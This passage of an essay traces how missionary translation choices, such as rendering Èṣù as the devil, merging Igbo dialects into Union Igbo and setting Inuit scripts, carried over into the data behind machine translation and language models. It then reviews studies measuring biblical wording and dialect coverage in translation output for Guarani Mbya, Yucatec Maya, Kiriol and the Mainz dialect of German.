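The word is probably not the only cause of such hostility. Missionaries also condemned the other *òrìṣà*, though they did not use any of their names for the devil. Igboin also cites attacks on shrines and ritual objects by Muslims, whose objections did not require Crowther's Bible. But the insults and changed names concern Èṣù specifically, so much of the blame for those lies with the translation.

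Some Christians defend the rendering. Ayo Turton, a Nigerian lawyer in the United States, wrote the fullest defence in reply to Oyeyemi. He points out that Oyeyemi himself had called Èṣù a trickster, mischief-maker and rebel. Turton reads the Bible as saying that Satan was once God's second-in-command and kept enforcing God's will even after God threw him out of heaven, as when he tested Job. He thinks that Yoruba hunters and farmers met other fallen angels, who offered game or victory in war in return for regular sacrifices, and that Èṣù was their leader. On this view, Yoruba religion described Èṣù's power accurately but lacked his history, which Christianity supplied.

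A Christian who already believes in fallen angels can accept this without contradiction, but it fails as a description of Yoruba belief because, as OkayAfrica objects, Yoruba tradition has no story of Èṣù being thrown out of heaven. Turton also notes that the Igbo, another Nigerian people, have the same dispute about their deity Ekwensu, though Crowther did not translate their Bible. He takes this as evidence that different peoples had met the same devil, but it fits equally well with missionaries repeatedly choosing the local trickster to stand for the devil.

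Igboin suggests that Yoruba people now have at least four figures named Èṣù, one each for traditional religion, Christianity, Islam and philosophy. On this account, Christians created a new being with an old name, and their usage makes sense within their faith. This describes modern Yoruba better than calling every Christian use a mistake. But the harm remains, because a child named after the traditional Èṣù still shares a classroom with children who know only the Christian one.

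### Two corrections at Google

In October 2015 the Kenyan writer Binyavanga Wainaina tagged Túbọ̀sún in a Facebook discussion about why Google Translate gave Èṣù for "devil" and "Satan". Túbọ̀sún answered that Google's engineers had probably taken their data from the Yoruba Bible. This was an informed guess, and the system could also have learned the equivalence from dictionaries or ordinary Yoruba Christian writing. Whatever the source, Google was repeating an equivalence that Crowther had printed 172 years earlier.

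Túbọ̀sún joined Google later that year to work on something else, and forgot about the matter until January 2016. Engineers many time zones away ran Google Translate, and he was surprised that he could persuade them to change it. He asked for suggestions on his Facebook page, and about a week later the translations had changed. On 16 January he announced that Èṣù had been "relieved of its perceived demonic duties".

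| Word entered | Google Translate in 2015 | After the January 2016 correction |
|---|---|---|
| devil | Èṣù | *bìlísì* |
| Satan | Èṣù | *Sàtánì* |
| demon | not reported | *ànjọ̀nú*, also from Arabic |
| Èṣù | not reported | Èṣù |

Two of the replacements were the loanwords that Crowther's circle had already used, so the correction required only somebody with access who preferred them.

About a year after Túbọ̀sún left Google, people told him that Google Translate was again rendering Èṣù as "devil", "demon" and "Satan". He could do nothing from outside. He returned in February 2019 as a linguist for African languages and reported that the original changes were back, "hopefully for good this time". He does not say what caused the reversal. Google was moving from statistical to neural translation in those years, and a newly trained model could easily have relearned to equate Èṣù with the devil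 from the same texts.

Crowther and Túbọ̀sún were both Yoruba speakers working for foreign organisations that controlled what Yoruba readers saw. Crowther's choice has lasted in print since 1843. Túbọ̀sún's was easier to make but also much easier to reverse, since it appears to have depended on one employee. His change and its reversal are good evidence that a company can quickly correct an inherited translation, and that the correction can then disappear without users being consulted.

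Worshippers had been campaigning publicly since 2014, when a group associated with the Ifá priest Solagbade Popoola chose 24 December as a day for teaching people about Yoruba religion. They march each year under the slogan #EsuIsNotSatan. In 2024 they marched in Lagos, Osogbo and cities abroad, and held events in Mexico, Spain and the United States. Afofun told Global Voices that some preachers had stopped using Èṣù for Satan, but that the school curriculum had not yet changed.

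He also credited the campaign with Google's change. Túbọ̀sún does not mention the campaign in his first-hand and much more detailed account, though it may still have helped start the conversation that reached him.

Afofun's remark, from December 2024, is the latest dated statement about Google's output. No published test seems to record what Google Translate or any large language model returned for these words in 2026. Such a test would have to include whole sentences as well as single words, because the right translation depends on which Èṣù the speaker means. Leaving Èṣù untranslated is right for a worshipper's prayer, but in an English version of a Yoruba sermon about the temptation of Jesus, it would turn the tempter into a Yoruba god.

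There is also no evidence that Google changed how Yoruba people used the word Èṣù, since Christians had been using it for the devil long before 2015. Túbọ̀sún worried mainly about children and non-speakers who might have no other source. The case is weak evidence of how often machine translation repeats missionary renderings, because Èṣù was unusually likely to attract attention. He had worshippers on several continents, a well-known Kenyan writer asking about him and, for a time, a Yoruba linguist inside Google. A mistranslated word in a language with 5,000 speakers would probably have none of these advantages.

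## How the choice of script and dialect changed languages

Missionaries usually chose a language's alphabet and written dialect early, after consulting a few speakers. Once books, teachers and readers depend on those choices, nobody can change them as fast as Google's engineers changed the Yoruba translation of "devil", which took about a week after a colleague asked them to. People still disagree about whether the standards the missionaries set helped.

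### Four decisions

A mission first had to choose a dialect. People in neighbouring districts may understand each other while using different words, but a printed verse can use only one of those words. Crowther based written Yoruba mainly on the speech of Oyo. Other translators mixed several dialects or printed separate books for each. Separate books cost more and had fewer readers each. Linguists call the dialect or mixture adopted for print and schools the *standard variety*.

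Most missions used the Roman alphabet, but some adapted or invented another script. The script affects whose books people can read and, later, which keyboards they can use.

Two missions using the same alphabet could still spell differently. Inuit in the western Canadian Arctic, for example, write the first sound of the English word "yes" as *y*, while other Inuit write it as *j*. Spelling rules also cover details such as whether to mark tone or long vowels.

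Translators also had to decide which dialects counted as one language. Dialects often form a chain in which people in neighboring villages understand each other but people at opposite ends do not. Linguists have no agreed way to divide such a chain into languages. A mission that printed one Bible for the whole chain treated it as a single language, while two missions that each printed their own Bible could split it into two languages.

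### Union Igbo

Igbo, the main language of south-eastern Nigeria, has many dialects, and speakers of one sometimes struggle to follow another. The Church Missionary Society, Crowther's employer, started work at Onitsha in 1857. The English missionary T. J. Dennis arrived there in 1894 knowing no Igbo, and after a year he still understood hardly any of the sermons. Yet by about 1900 he had translated the whole New Testament into the Onitsha dialect, building on a few books that J. C. Taylor, a Sierra Leonean with Igbo parents, had already translated.

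In his Igbo lecture *Tomorrow is Uncertain*, the novelist Chinua Achebe (1999) says that Dennis worried about the number of dialects and wanted one Bible that all Igbo people could read. One Bible would also be cheaper than three or four. In August 1904, while Dennis was away, a meeting of several missions approved two translations, one in Onitsha Igbo and one in Isuama, a form of Igbo that missionaries had used in print since 1857. Dennis called another meeting in 1905 and arranged for his bishop, who supported him, to preside. Some of those present disagreed but kept quiet.

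In October 1906 Dennis moved to Egbu, near Owerri, and began translating the Bible into Union Igbo, a new mixture of dialects. He and his helpers combined words from different districts. According to *A History of the Igbo Language*, they used terms that people understood in the Onitsha, Owerri, Unwana, Arochukwu and Bonny dialects. The British and Foreign Bible Society published the whole Bible in London in 1913 as *Bible nsọ, nke nānagide Testament Ochie na Testament Ọhu n'asusu Ibo*. Its library record gives the language as Igbo "in a union of various dialects". One history of the project is titled *An Igbo Esperanto* (2002), after the invented international language.

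Achebe did not object to a standard as such. He approved of what Crowther had done for Yoruba, because anyone could go to where Oyo was spoken and ask what a word meant. Union Igbo was not the speech of any one place. Dennis kept asking whether people understood it but, Achebe says, never whether they would sing or weep in it. Achebe also blames contempt for Igbo. In 1912 Dennis had written of its "poverty" and put it among "barbarous languages". After 1913 he stopped the printers from reissuing the Onitsha version, so readers could not choose between it and the Union version.

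The best evidence that Igbo Christians had little say comes from G. T. Basden, a missionary who disliked Union Igbo. He pointed out that nobody would mix the dialects of Lancashire, Devon, Cornwall and Somerset in an English Bible. In 1918 he sent a questionnaire to the mission's workers. All the Europeans replied, but among the Igbo clergy only the three youngest did. Basden reported that the others were "afraid to state their opinions on paper".

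Some Igbo people did want the new Bible. In 1919 trainee teachers at Awka College voted 19 to 15 in favour of it. One said that if they learned to read it, people would understand them wherever they were posted. Achebe thinks this was foolish, since blacksmiths from Awka, including his own grandfather, had always travelled throughout Igboland without learning a special language. But a blacksmith could reword something a customer didn't understand, which isn't possible in print, so the trainee had a point. The vote is weak evidence for either side, because a visitor from the Bible Society collected it and was openly pleased with the result.

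In 1929, twelve years after Dennis died, a school inspector and a London linguist proposed a new spelling with extra letters for sounds that the old one did not distinguish. Catholics accepted it but Anglicans refused. The two churches ran most of the schools, and the quarrel lasted until a government committee's compromise in 1961. Publishers could change the spelling without changing the dialect. For example, Dennis and Achinivu's *Ozi o̳ma de ka Luk de̳re̳ ya n'akwøkwo̳* (1950) has Luke in Union Igbo but in the new letters.

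Central Igbo, based on the dialects around Owerri and Umuahia, replaced Union Igbo in schoolbooks, and Standard Igbo followed in the 1970s. Igbo teachers and scholars did most of the work on Standard Igbo, but Achebe considered them Dennis's heirs because they still wanted everybody to write the same way. He complained that teachers told children who wrote *fa*, the Onitsha word for "they", to cross it out and write *ha*.

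The evidence does not support Achebe's claim that Dennis is responsible for the weakness of Igbo literature compared with Yoruba. The spelling quarrel lasted more than thirty years and would have discouraged authors and publishers even if Dennis had chosen a single dialect. English was also the language of good jobs. *Bible Translation in Anglican Missionary Expansion in Igboland Nigeria, 1857–1960* finds that translation enriched Igbo vocabulary, but that the English Bible is still more widely used than the Igbo ones. Comparing Igbo with Yoruba cannot separate the effects of Dennis's translation, the spelling quarrel and English. Achebe's claim that Igbo readers never got to choose is better supported.

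### Inuit writing in Canada

About 70,000 Inuit live in Canada, mostly in the Arctic, and they use the name Inuktut for all their dialects. By 2019 they had nine writing systems, which different missions and governments had introduced since the 1700s.

Moravian missionaries developed a Roman spelling in Greenland and took it to Labrador, according to Tusaalanga's *Writing the Inuit Language*. Labrador's schools were using it by the 1790s. Further west, the Anglicans John Horden and Edwin Watkins adapted the *syllabics* that the Methodist James Evans had devised in 1840 for Cree, an unrelated language. In this script the shape of a symbol gives the consonant and the direction it faces gives the vowel, so ᐱ is *pi*, ᐳ is *pu* and ᐸ is *pa*. Horden and Watkins made the Inuktitut version in the 1850s, and Edmund Peck published Bible translations in it from the 1870s. Writing spread quickly as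 Inuit travelling between regions taught one another.

A typewriter later changed how Inuit in Nunavik, the northern part of Quebec, wrote their language. Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami's *Inuktut Qaliujaaqpait and Translation* (2025), a guide by the organisation that represents Inuit nationally, explains that in the 1970s the metal ball that carried the IBM Selectric's type had no room for the full set of syllabics. Inuit in Nunavik therefore lost the column for syllables ending in *ai*, such as ᐯ for *pai*. They got it back in 2001.

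The Inuit Cultural Institute tried to reduce the confusion in 1976 by adopting one set of syllabics and one matching Roman spelling. Most of what is now Nunavut adopted this dual system, but other regions kept their own. In 2011 a national education strategy recommended a single orthography so that regions could share schoolbooks. Specialists from each region then spent eight years designing one in consultation with elders and teachers. On 10 September 2019 the board of Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami (ITK) unanimously approved Inuktut Qaliujaaqpait, which uses Roman letters.

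Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami's resolution *Approval of the Proposed Inuktut Qaliujaaqpait Orthography* (2019) gives two practical reasons for adopting the new orthography. Tests had found that Inuit could read and write material from other regions more easily in it, and it needed no accents or other marks that are awkward to type. A background note in *ITK Board of Directors Adopts Inuktut Qaliujaaqpait as Unified Orthography for Inuktut* (2019) adds that most young people in the syllabics regions already knew Roman letters. Syllabics also had no standard symbols for some dialects' sounds, such as *f* and *rh*.

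ITK's president, Natan Obed, presented the decision as a matter of self-determination, since colonisers had introduced the older systems. Achebe hated Union Igbo most for telling people which words to use, and the new system does not do that. In the Inuvialuit region alone, Ryder (2018), in *Setting A Standard*, found three words for scissors: *kiputik*, *hallihik* and *kivyautik*. Speakers of all three dialects can write their own word in the new letters, and ITK set no rules of spelling or grammar beyond matching letters to sounds. The system still required compromises, such as the Inuvialuit having to use *j* for the sound they had always written as *y*.

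The board kept the older systems too. Regions can go on teaching syllabics, and Nunavut's Inuit organisation immediately said that it would. Keeping the older systems was probably the only way to get agreement. In the early 2000s, when an international Inuit body was considering a common system, most Canadian Inuit opposed giving up syllabics and considered them their own, according to Nunatsiaq News' *ICC shouldn’t give up on language work*. Ryder explains that syllabics were the first script many elders learned and still have religious meaning for them. Sandra Inutiq, then Nunavut's language commissioner, told Up Here, a northern magazine, that a standard was urgent, but asked how to make one without people feeling "like you are degrading or taking away".

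Simon, a former president of ITK, called the vote a proud moment, but readers' reactions were more mixed. In the comments under Bell's report, *National Inuit org approves new unified writing system*, one reader vowed to write only in syllabics, and another replied that white people had invented those too. A third hoped the new letters would help young people who had never learned syllabics. These anonymous comments can't show how common each view was.

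It is also unclear how many people now use the new system. Weber (2019), in *Inuit combine nine different scripts for writing Inuktitut into one*, reported that ITK planned to use it in national publications and new school materials. In its 2025 guide, ITK still says it doesn't expect translators to use the system without training, which suggests that the system had not become routine after six years.

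### Language boundaries and ethnic identity

Union Igbo was meant to join dialects whose speakers already considered themselves Igbo. Elsewhere, missionaries helped decide who belonged to a people. Patrick Harries, a historian of southern Africa, described such a case in his work on Tsonga and in *Butterflies and Barbarians* (2007).

Swiss Protestants settled in the northern Transvaal, now part of South Africa, in 1875. They brought books in Sesotho, but many of their neighbours were refugees from what is now Mozambique, whose speech was quite different. The refugees came from several places and did not all speak alike. The missionaries created one written language from their speech and called it Gwamba, and later Thonga or Tsonga.

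Other Swiss missionaries then started work on the coast around Lourenço Marques, now Maputo, where the inland books sounded foreign. In the quarrel that followed within the mission, Henri Berthoud wanted to keep a single written language for the whole area. Henri-Alexandre Junod, who worked on the coast, considered the local speech a separate language, Ronga, and published a grammar of it in 1896. Ronga got its own books, and linguists still list it and Tsonga as separate languages, although their speakers can largely understand one another.

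Harries stresses that the people whom the missionaries called Tsonga had not thought of themselves as one people. Junod admitted that they had little sense of unity and that their name came from outsiders. But schools taught the language, officials used the name, and the apartheid government later set up a "homeland" called Gazankulu for Tsonga speakers. By then many people had adopted the name. The government could use a category that the missionaries' books had helped to create, though the missionaries were not responsible for apartheid.

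Zambians belong to some seventy tribes, yet in national politics people usually talk about four language groups: Bemba, Nyanja, Tonga and Lozi. In *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Cleavages* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Posner traces these four groups to three causes. Missions concentrated on a few languages for their Bibles and schools, so neighbouring peoples learned to read in a language not their own. The colonial government approved the same few languages for teaching. Migrants to the copper mines and towns then needed a common language and took up the main one spoken there.

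In Zambia's 2010 census, about 21% of people gave their tribe as Bemba, but 33% mainly spoke Bemba. About 19% mainly spoke Nyanja or the closely related Chewa, but only about 7% were Chewa by tribe. Tonga and Lozi did not spread in the same way. About 14% of people were Tonga and 11% mainly spoke Tonga, while Lozi was roughly 6% on both counts. All four languages had Bibles and a place in schools, but Bemba was the language of the mining towns and Nyanja of the capital. A language probably needed print to spread, but which of the printed languages spread probably depended on where the jobs were.

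In *Institutions and Ethnic Politics in Africa* (2005), Posner argues that Zambians kept their tribal identities alongside the larger language identities that missions and governments had supplied, and used whichever was more useful. When only one party was legal, elections were local contests and voters favoured candidates from their own tribe. In multi-party elections, where parties had to win nationally, voters paid more attention to the larger language groups.

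### What speakers gained from a standard

Shared spelling has practical advantages that critics of missions sometimes overlook. A small language community cannot afford separate textbooks for every dialect. Duane Smith, who chaired the Inuvialuit Regional Corporation, supported the 2019 spelling system for this reason. Only about 20% of Inuvialuit were fluent, and he wanted teachers to be able to use materials from other regions.

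Newspapers also need a fairly settled spelling and enough readers. Greenland has had a newspaper in its own language, *Atuagagdliutit*, since 1861, and its first editor, Rasmus Berthelsen, was a Greenlander. The Batswana who objected to Moffat's spelling did so in a mission newspaper. Pita Nwana's *Omenuko*, the first Igbo novel, came out in 1933 in the Protestant spelling. Publishers reissued it in the later spellings, and generations of children learned to read with it.

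Achebe had urged schools to let children write in their own dialects and had helped to edit a book of poems on that principle. Igbo scholars who wanted a standard had a good reply. The critic Donatus Nwoga objected that writers in many old literary languages speak a dialect at home and use the standard on paper. A novelist could still use dialect to show where a character came from. Neither man wanted outsiders to decide the matter, but they disagreed about whether Igbo people should choose a common form right away or wait for popular books to create one.

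### Which varieties language models know

Large language models raise all four decisions again, because a model has to write in some dialect, script and spelling whenever it answers. There is little evidence on which ones models use. There seems to be no published test of which Igbo dialect, or which of the nine Inuit systems, a general LLM uses when nobody specifies one, although researchers have tested models on Igbo culture. The clearest recent numbers are for a dialect of German, one of the best-supported languages in computing.

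Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, studied the dialect of Mainz, in which *Schimmes* means hunger and *Bitzelwasser* means fizzy mineral water. They scanned a 1966 dictionary, extracted 2,351 words with their Standard German meanings, and kept 1,851 for the main test. They asked twelve open models to define dialect words and to supply the dialect word for a given meaning. For comparison, they also tested the models on definitions in English. A second model graded the definitions, and a manual check found its grading slightly too generous.

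| Model | Mainz words defined correctly | English words defined correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 6.27% | 91.69% |
| Phi-4 14B | 5.40% | 90.59% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.92% | 91.19% |
| Leo-HessianAI 70B, built for German | 4.81% | 81.88% |
| Average of all twelve | 4.24% | 86.89% |

The models did even worse at producing the words, averaging 0.56%. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 1.51%, or about 28 of 1,851 words. Giving the models worked examples raised the best score for definitions to only 9.24%.

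The test is severe because many of the words are rare, some may be unfamiliar to younger people in Mainz, and a model could understand a sentence without knowing every word in it. It also left out the strongest commercial models, which may do better. But even a model built for German failed on almost all the words, so being good at a standard language does not make a model good at its dialects. Models would probably do no better on an Igbo or Inuit dialect, which has much less text in related varieties.

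Bui and colleagues found in 2025 that LLMs systematically discriminate against speakers of German dialects compared with speakers of Standard German. Yet they also cite a survey in which many dialect speakers said they would like to use LLMs in their own dialect.

Rewriting can also reduce variety. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, reports a 2026 study by Sourati and colleagues of more than 880,000 texts. When LLMs rewrote these texts, the core content survived, but the writing varied less in complexity and carried fewer signs of who had written it. Chang writes about Hakka, a Chinese language that is losing speakers in Taiwan, and notes that nobody has shown the same effect in Hakka.

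### How a default becomes a standard

Suppose 70% of the Igbo text in a model's training data has *ha* for "they" and 30% has *fa*. A model that always picks the most probable word would write *ha* every time unless something in the request pointed to Onitsha Igbo. Many systems allow some randomness, so *fa* would appear occasionally, but developers usually keep the randomness low because users want reliable answers. The more common form in the data can therefore make up nearly all of the output.

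The output can then affect people and later models. A student might copy the model's spelling into an essay, and a teacher with no dictionary might use the model to check it. If developers later train on web pages that models wrote, the majority form will become even more common. Chang notes that in one 2024 experiment, vocabulary and grammar became less varied after repeated training on machine-made text. Nobody has followed the whole cycle in a minority language, and he points out that human correction or new local writing could break it.

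The engineers who build a translation app choose its data and settings, but they need not have any opinion about Igbo pronouns. Dennis, by contrast, had to hold meetings, and his opponents knew whom to argue with. Basden could send out a questionnaire about Union Igbo because it had a name and an author. Users of a translation app may not notice that its output is in a particular dialect, especially if they are still learning the language and assume the output is correct.

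A model's training data can also preserve old language boundaries. If a collection has separate Bibles for Tsonga and Ronga, developers will naturally label them as two languages, because the Swiss missionaries did. A single label can hide problems too. Chang warns that a language's average score can improve while some of its dialects remain badly served, and that a system may list a language as supported but spell it inconsistently.

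### Serving several varieties at once

Dennis wanted one Bible partly because each extra version meant more type, paper and shipping. A language model that has learned several varieties of a language can write in any of them for different users at little extra cost. Developers would label each training text by dialect and spelling, train the model to follow the label, and let users choose. The model could also continue in whatever variety the user had written in.

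Differences in script and spelling are the easy ones for software to handle. A phone can hold every version of the script, whereas a typewriter ball had room for only one. ITK offers an online converter between Inuktut Qaliujaaqpait and seven of the older systems, though users have to add the capital letters afterwards. When Google added Inuktut to Google Translate in 2024, it offered both syllabics and Roman letters.

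Dialects are much harder, because a converter changes letters but not words. It can rewrite *kiputik* in syllabics, but it can't replace it with *hallihik*, the word a reader in Aklavik would use. A model could make that substitution only if it had learned both words, and the Mainz results suggest that today's models often haven't. Somebody would have to record the missing words and check the output with speakers of each dialect. The cost that led Dennis to mix his dialects would therefore move from printing to collecting words and checking output, and a developer could be as tempted as he was to save money by settling for one version.

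Some communities may want only one version. Chang accepts that shared conventions help teaching and let people communicate across regions. A school that has just agreed on a spelling will not want a chatbot to offer pupils four others. ITK's approach would suit a model quite well here. The model would use one common form for material that every region shares and provide local forms on request.

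## How much Bible language passes into machine translation

The dialect and spelling a model writes depend on the texts it learned from, and for many small languages most of those texts are Bible translations. If a model also picks up the missionaries' wording, it could keep spreading it without anybody intending to. Google's use of Èṣù for the devil was probably one example. Two experiments have looked for others by training translation models with and without Bible verses, and both found only a little biblical wording in the results. But both translated from an Indigenous language into English or Spanish, so they don't show what speakers would read in their own language.

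### Why so much training text is biblical

To train a translation model, someone has to find parallel text and match its sentences. Matching can be tedious because translators of novels and manuals split long sentences, merge short ones and leave things out. Bible translators keep the chapter and verse numbers, so software can pair Mark 4:3 in a small language with Mark 4:3 in English without any knowledge of either language. *Machine Translation between English and Syriac (East Syriac Dialect)* (2026) describes a short program that does this by cutting the running text at each number and putting the matching verses on one line.

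The Bible is also a lot of text for a language with no newspaper. A Protestant Bible has about 31,000 verses, and the New Testament alone has just under 8,000. Many translations are free to download. Alastruey and colleagues had Bible text in about 1,600 languages when they built Meta's system for that many. Their next-widest collections of translated sentences covered about 500. For a large share of the languages they wanted to include, they found no translated sentences outside the Bible. They also saw translation quality improve noticeably at around 40,000 sentence pairs, which is roughly a Bible plus one other source, so a language with only a full Bible falls just short.

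Machine translation for larger languages can depend on religious text too. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, but the standard Yoruba–English collections in *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) were 30,760 Bible verses and 459,871 sentences from the Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish magazines in hundreds of languages. Models trained on the Witnesses' text translated text on other subjects poorly, so the paper introduces a new test set from sources including news reports, proverbs and a film transcript.

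Secular text sometimes exists but takes longer to get. The Syriac researchers received some after their deadline, and they say their system is suited only to biblical vocabulary.

### Google Translate's prophecies

In 2018 users of Google Translate noticed that typing nonsense could produce text resembling scripture. *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that when somebody typed "ag" over and over and translated it from Irish, the program returned an English sentence that put the tribe of the sons of Gershon at 150,000. The census in the Book of Numbers counts 7,500 Gershonites, so the program had made up a sentence that sounded biblical rather than quoting a verse.

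In January 2019 Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, explained why the system had turned gibberish into Bible-like text. He told James Vincent, in The Verge's *Google’s head of translation on fighting bias in language*, that Google trained its models on whatever translations it could find on the web, and for some languages the first it found were of the Bible. A model that receives gibberish, Hughes said, falls back on something common on the output side of its training data. Legal documents would have produced legalese, and aircraft manuals would have produced flight instructions. Earlier, a Google spokesperson had said only that nonsense input had produced nonsense output, and some people on Twitter had blamed ghosts or demons.

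The explanation fits how these models work. A model chooses each word based partly on the sentence it is translating and partly on the words it has already written. Gibberish gives it almost nothing to translate, so it continues with whatever usually came next in its training text. A real sentence constrains the output far more. The prophecies were therefore good evidence that Google had trained on the Bible, but not of how often biblical wording reached people who typed something sensible.

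### What BLEU can and cannot detect

Later researchers tested sensible sentences and scored the results with BLEU, the measure of overlap with a human translation that SIL's researchers used for their Bible drafts. It calculates what fraction of the output's single words also occur in the human version, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It combines the four fractions, *p*₁ to *p*₄, like this:

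BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

*B* is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version, in which case it lowers the score.

In one sentence from the Guarani experiment described below, the human translation was "one day he went to the woods again", and the model wrote "one day he went again to the woods". If the full stop counts as a word, all nine words match, but only five of the eight pairs, three of the seven triples and one of the six sequences of four match. The fractions multiply to about 0.045, whose fourth root is 0.46, so the sentence scores 46, although most readers would call the translation correct.

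BLEU also doesn't identify inherited wording. In the same experiment, a model translated a sentence meaning "he killed three tapirs" as "he killed three of the jesus". The translation scored 24, well above the model's average, because "he killed three" was correct. Finding biblical language requires either a human reader or a separate measure designed to detect it.

### Guarani Mbya: verses added to a dictionary

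Guarani Mbya has about 8,000 speakers, mostly in the south and south-east of Brazil. A team at IBM Research was working with the Tenondé Porã community in São Paulo to build writing tools for high-school students. In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) tested how training on Bible verses affected a machine translator from Guarani Mbya into English. They call the Bible "culturally toxic" as training data for Indigenous languages because of its part in forced conversion and colonial violence, but acknowledge that it is sacred to millions of people, including some Indigenous people. Guarani Christians may well dislike the label, but the experiment does not depend on it.

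The researchers collected 3,155 pairs of everyday sentences from a dictionary, traditional stories and teaching texts, and kept another 300 for testing. They also took 6,340 verses from the Guarani Mbya New Testament and kept 970 from Matthew for testing. Robert Dooley, a linguist who worked for the missionary organisation SIL, had compiled all the everyday material, so the experiment did not compare the Bible verses with text from an independent source.

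They started with a German-to-English translation system and fine-tuned it on different mixtures of training data. They also trained some versions on New Testaments in other Indigenous languages, in case related languages helped. The table gives the average BLEU score of each version.

| Training text | Everyday sentences | Verses from Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| None (the German system as it was) | 1 | 1 |
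| Guarani Mbya verses | 7 | 24 |
| Verses in 10 related languages | 4 | 11 |
| Verses in 39 Indigenous languages | 6 | 16 |
| Everyday sentences | 11 | 3 |
| Guarani Mbya verses, then everyday sentences | 15 | 11 |
| Verses in 10 languages, then everyday sentences | 14 | 7 |
| Verses in 39 languages, then everyday sentences | 15 | 8 |
| Guarani Mbya verses and everyday sentences together | 15 | 28 |

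A model trained only on Bible verses translated everyday sentences poorly, even though there were twice as many verses as everyday sentence pairs. It scored 7 with all 6,340 verses, the same as with only 1,000 everyday pairs, so one everyday pair was about as useful as six verses for this purpose. Adding the verses to the full everyday set raised the score from 11 to 15, and it made little difference whether the model learned from the verses first or from everything at once. Adding Bibles in other languages did not help.

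The model trained only on Bible verses translated ordinary sentences into Gospel-like language. It translated "is your father at home?" as "but what do you want me to do for you", and the opening of a story about a giant as "there were two men in the crowd".

The combined model did this much less. The researchers read all 300 of its everyday translations, looked for words such as "God", "cross" and "disciples", and searched the internet for suspicious phrases. They marked 14 translations, or 4.7%, as possibly biblical. Only two were clear, because they contained the word "Jesus". One was the sentence about the tapirs, and the other mentioned a hat that would belong to Jesus. The other 12 are much weaker evidence, such as "once again he washed his feet", where the original was about a man whose foot had stuck, and "the dove dove", where it was about mosquitoes biting a sleeper.

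At least one of the 14 probably has nothing to do with the Bible. The model translated a phrase for a sawing cable as "small tree with adjective subordinate prayer". In Portuguese, *oração* means both "prayer" and "clause", and the researchers had translated the dictionary's Portuguese into English with a commercial service, so the "prayer" almost certainly began as a note about grammar. A model trained only on the everyday sentences also repeated the dictionary's abbreviation for "literally", describing a wound that had "already healed lit." This supports what Hughes said about legal documents and flight manuals, that a model can repeat patterns from any text it is trained on.

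The researchers did not report the same count for the model without verses, so some of the doubtful phrases might have appeared anyway. On this evidence, clear contamination affected two outputs in 300, and the true figure was probably no higher than 13. Even the lower rate would be noticeable in a school, where a student who translated 20 sentences a day would see misplaced Bible language about once a week.

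Domingues and colleagues advised against releasing the combined translator to the general public, partly because it could misrepresent Guarani culture to outsiders. They thought community members could use it if they urgently needed a translator and understood the risk, but left the final decision to the community. A filter for words like "Jesus" would catch only the obvious biblical language. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) cites the Guarani study as a reason for using no religious text.

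### Yucatec Maya: verses in place of other text

*On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible* (2026), a master's thesis from the University of Washington, is about Yucatec Maya, the language that Franciscan friars set out to reorder in the sixteenth century. It describes experiments translating Maya into Spanish with TowerInstruct, an LLM already adapted for translation, and T5S, a model built for Spanish. Each model was fine-tuned seven times on different mixtures of text, with the Bible's share ranging from none to all.

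Translation quality fell as the Bible's share of the text rose, with every increase for TowerInstruct and less regularly for T5S. Neither model benefited from more text when most of it was biblical.

The thesis used two methods to look for biblical Spanish in the output. One turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings, and measures how close the output is to the Spanish Bible. The other uses a statistical test to find word sequences typical of the Bible. Drift in meaning towards biblical Spanish was negligible in every mixture except when T5S was trained on part of the Bible text and nothing else.

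The thesis also reports a survey of 84 Yucatec Maya speakers. Most supported machine translation for their language, but they were concerned about who would control the data, about training on colonial texts, and about "epistemic extractivism", in which outsiders take a community's knowledge for their own purposes. The sample is small for a language with more than 700,000 speakers. Still, the measurements cannot answer the objection to missionary texts, because a speaker can dislike their use even if no verse ever appears in a translation. The thesis recommends that developers give priority to text that communities produce themselves, on the subjects people want to translate, even when such text is scarce.

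### Why the verses helped in one study and hurt in the other

The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether Bible verses improve machine translation. The main reason is probably that Domingues and colleagues added verses to the everyday Guarani sentences, whereas in the Maya experiments a larger share of Bible text meant a smaller share of everything else. The verses tripled the Guarani model's training text without replacing any of its 3,155 everyday pairs. This difference may not be the whole explanation, since more text did not help the Maya models when most of it was biblical. Perhaps the everyday Guarani set was so small that almost any extra Guarani was useful.

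The findings on wording are easier to reconcile. The Guarani researchers looked for individual words, while the method that found no drift in Maya compared overall meaning. Two sentences in 300 that mention Jesus would hardly change an average. Both studies could therefore be right that biblical wording is rare, though a Maya reader might still occasionally find a Bible verse in the translation of an unrelated text.

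Both also found that a model trained only on the Bible translates ordinary subjects badly. Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025), in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, found the same in Kiriol, the Portuguese-based creole that more than 90% of people in Guinea-Bissau speak. Of their 38,578 sentences, nearly 30,000 came from the Bible, about 7,100 from the Jehovah's Witnesses and 1,603 from a dictionary. They trained models from scratch to translate between Kiriol and both English and Portuguese, and tested them on 1,000 of the dictionary sentences. Models trained only on religious text averaged 4.23 BLEU, which is close to useless.

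Rowe and colleagues then added 300 or 600 of the remaining dictionary sentences, and the score rose by between 4.0 and 6.7 points. The best version was trained on 600 of these sentences, repeated five times each, and they made up less than 2% of the different sentences in its training data. However, a native speaker who rated a small sample of translations for accuracy and fluency noticed hardly any improvement. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both versions were still too poor for the difference to show. A few hundred everyday sentences can improve a model, but they did not make this one usable.

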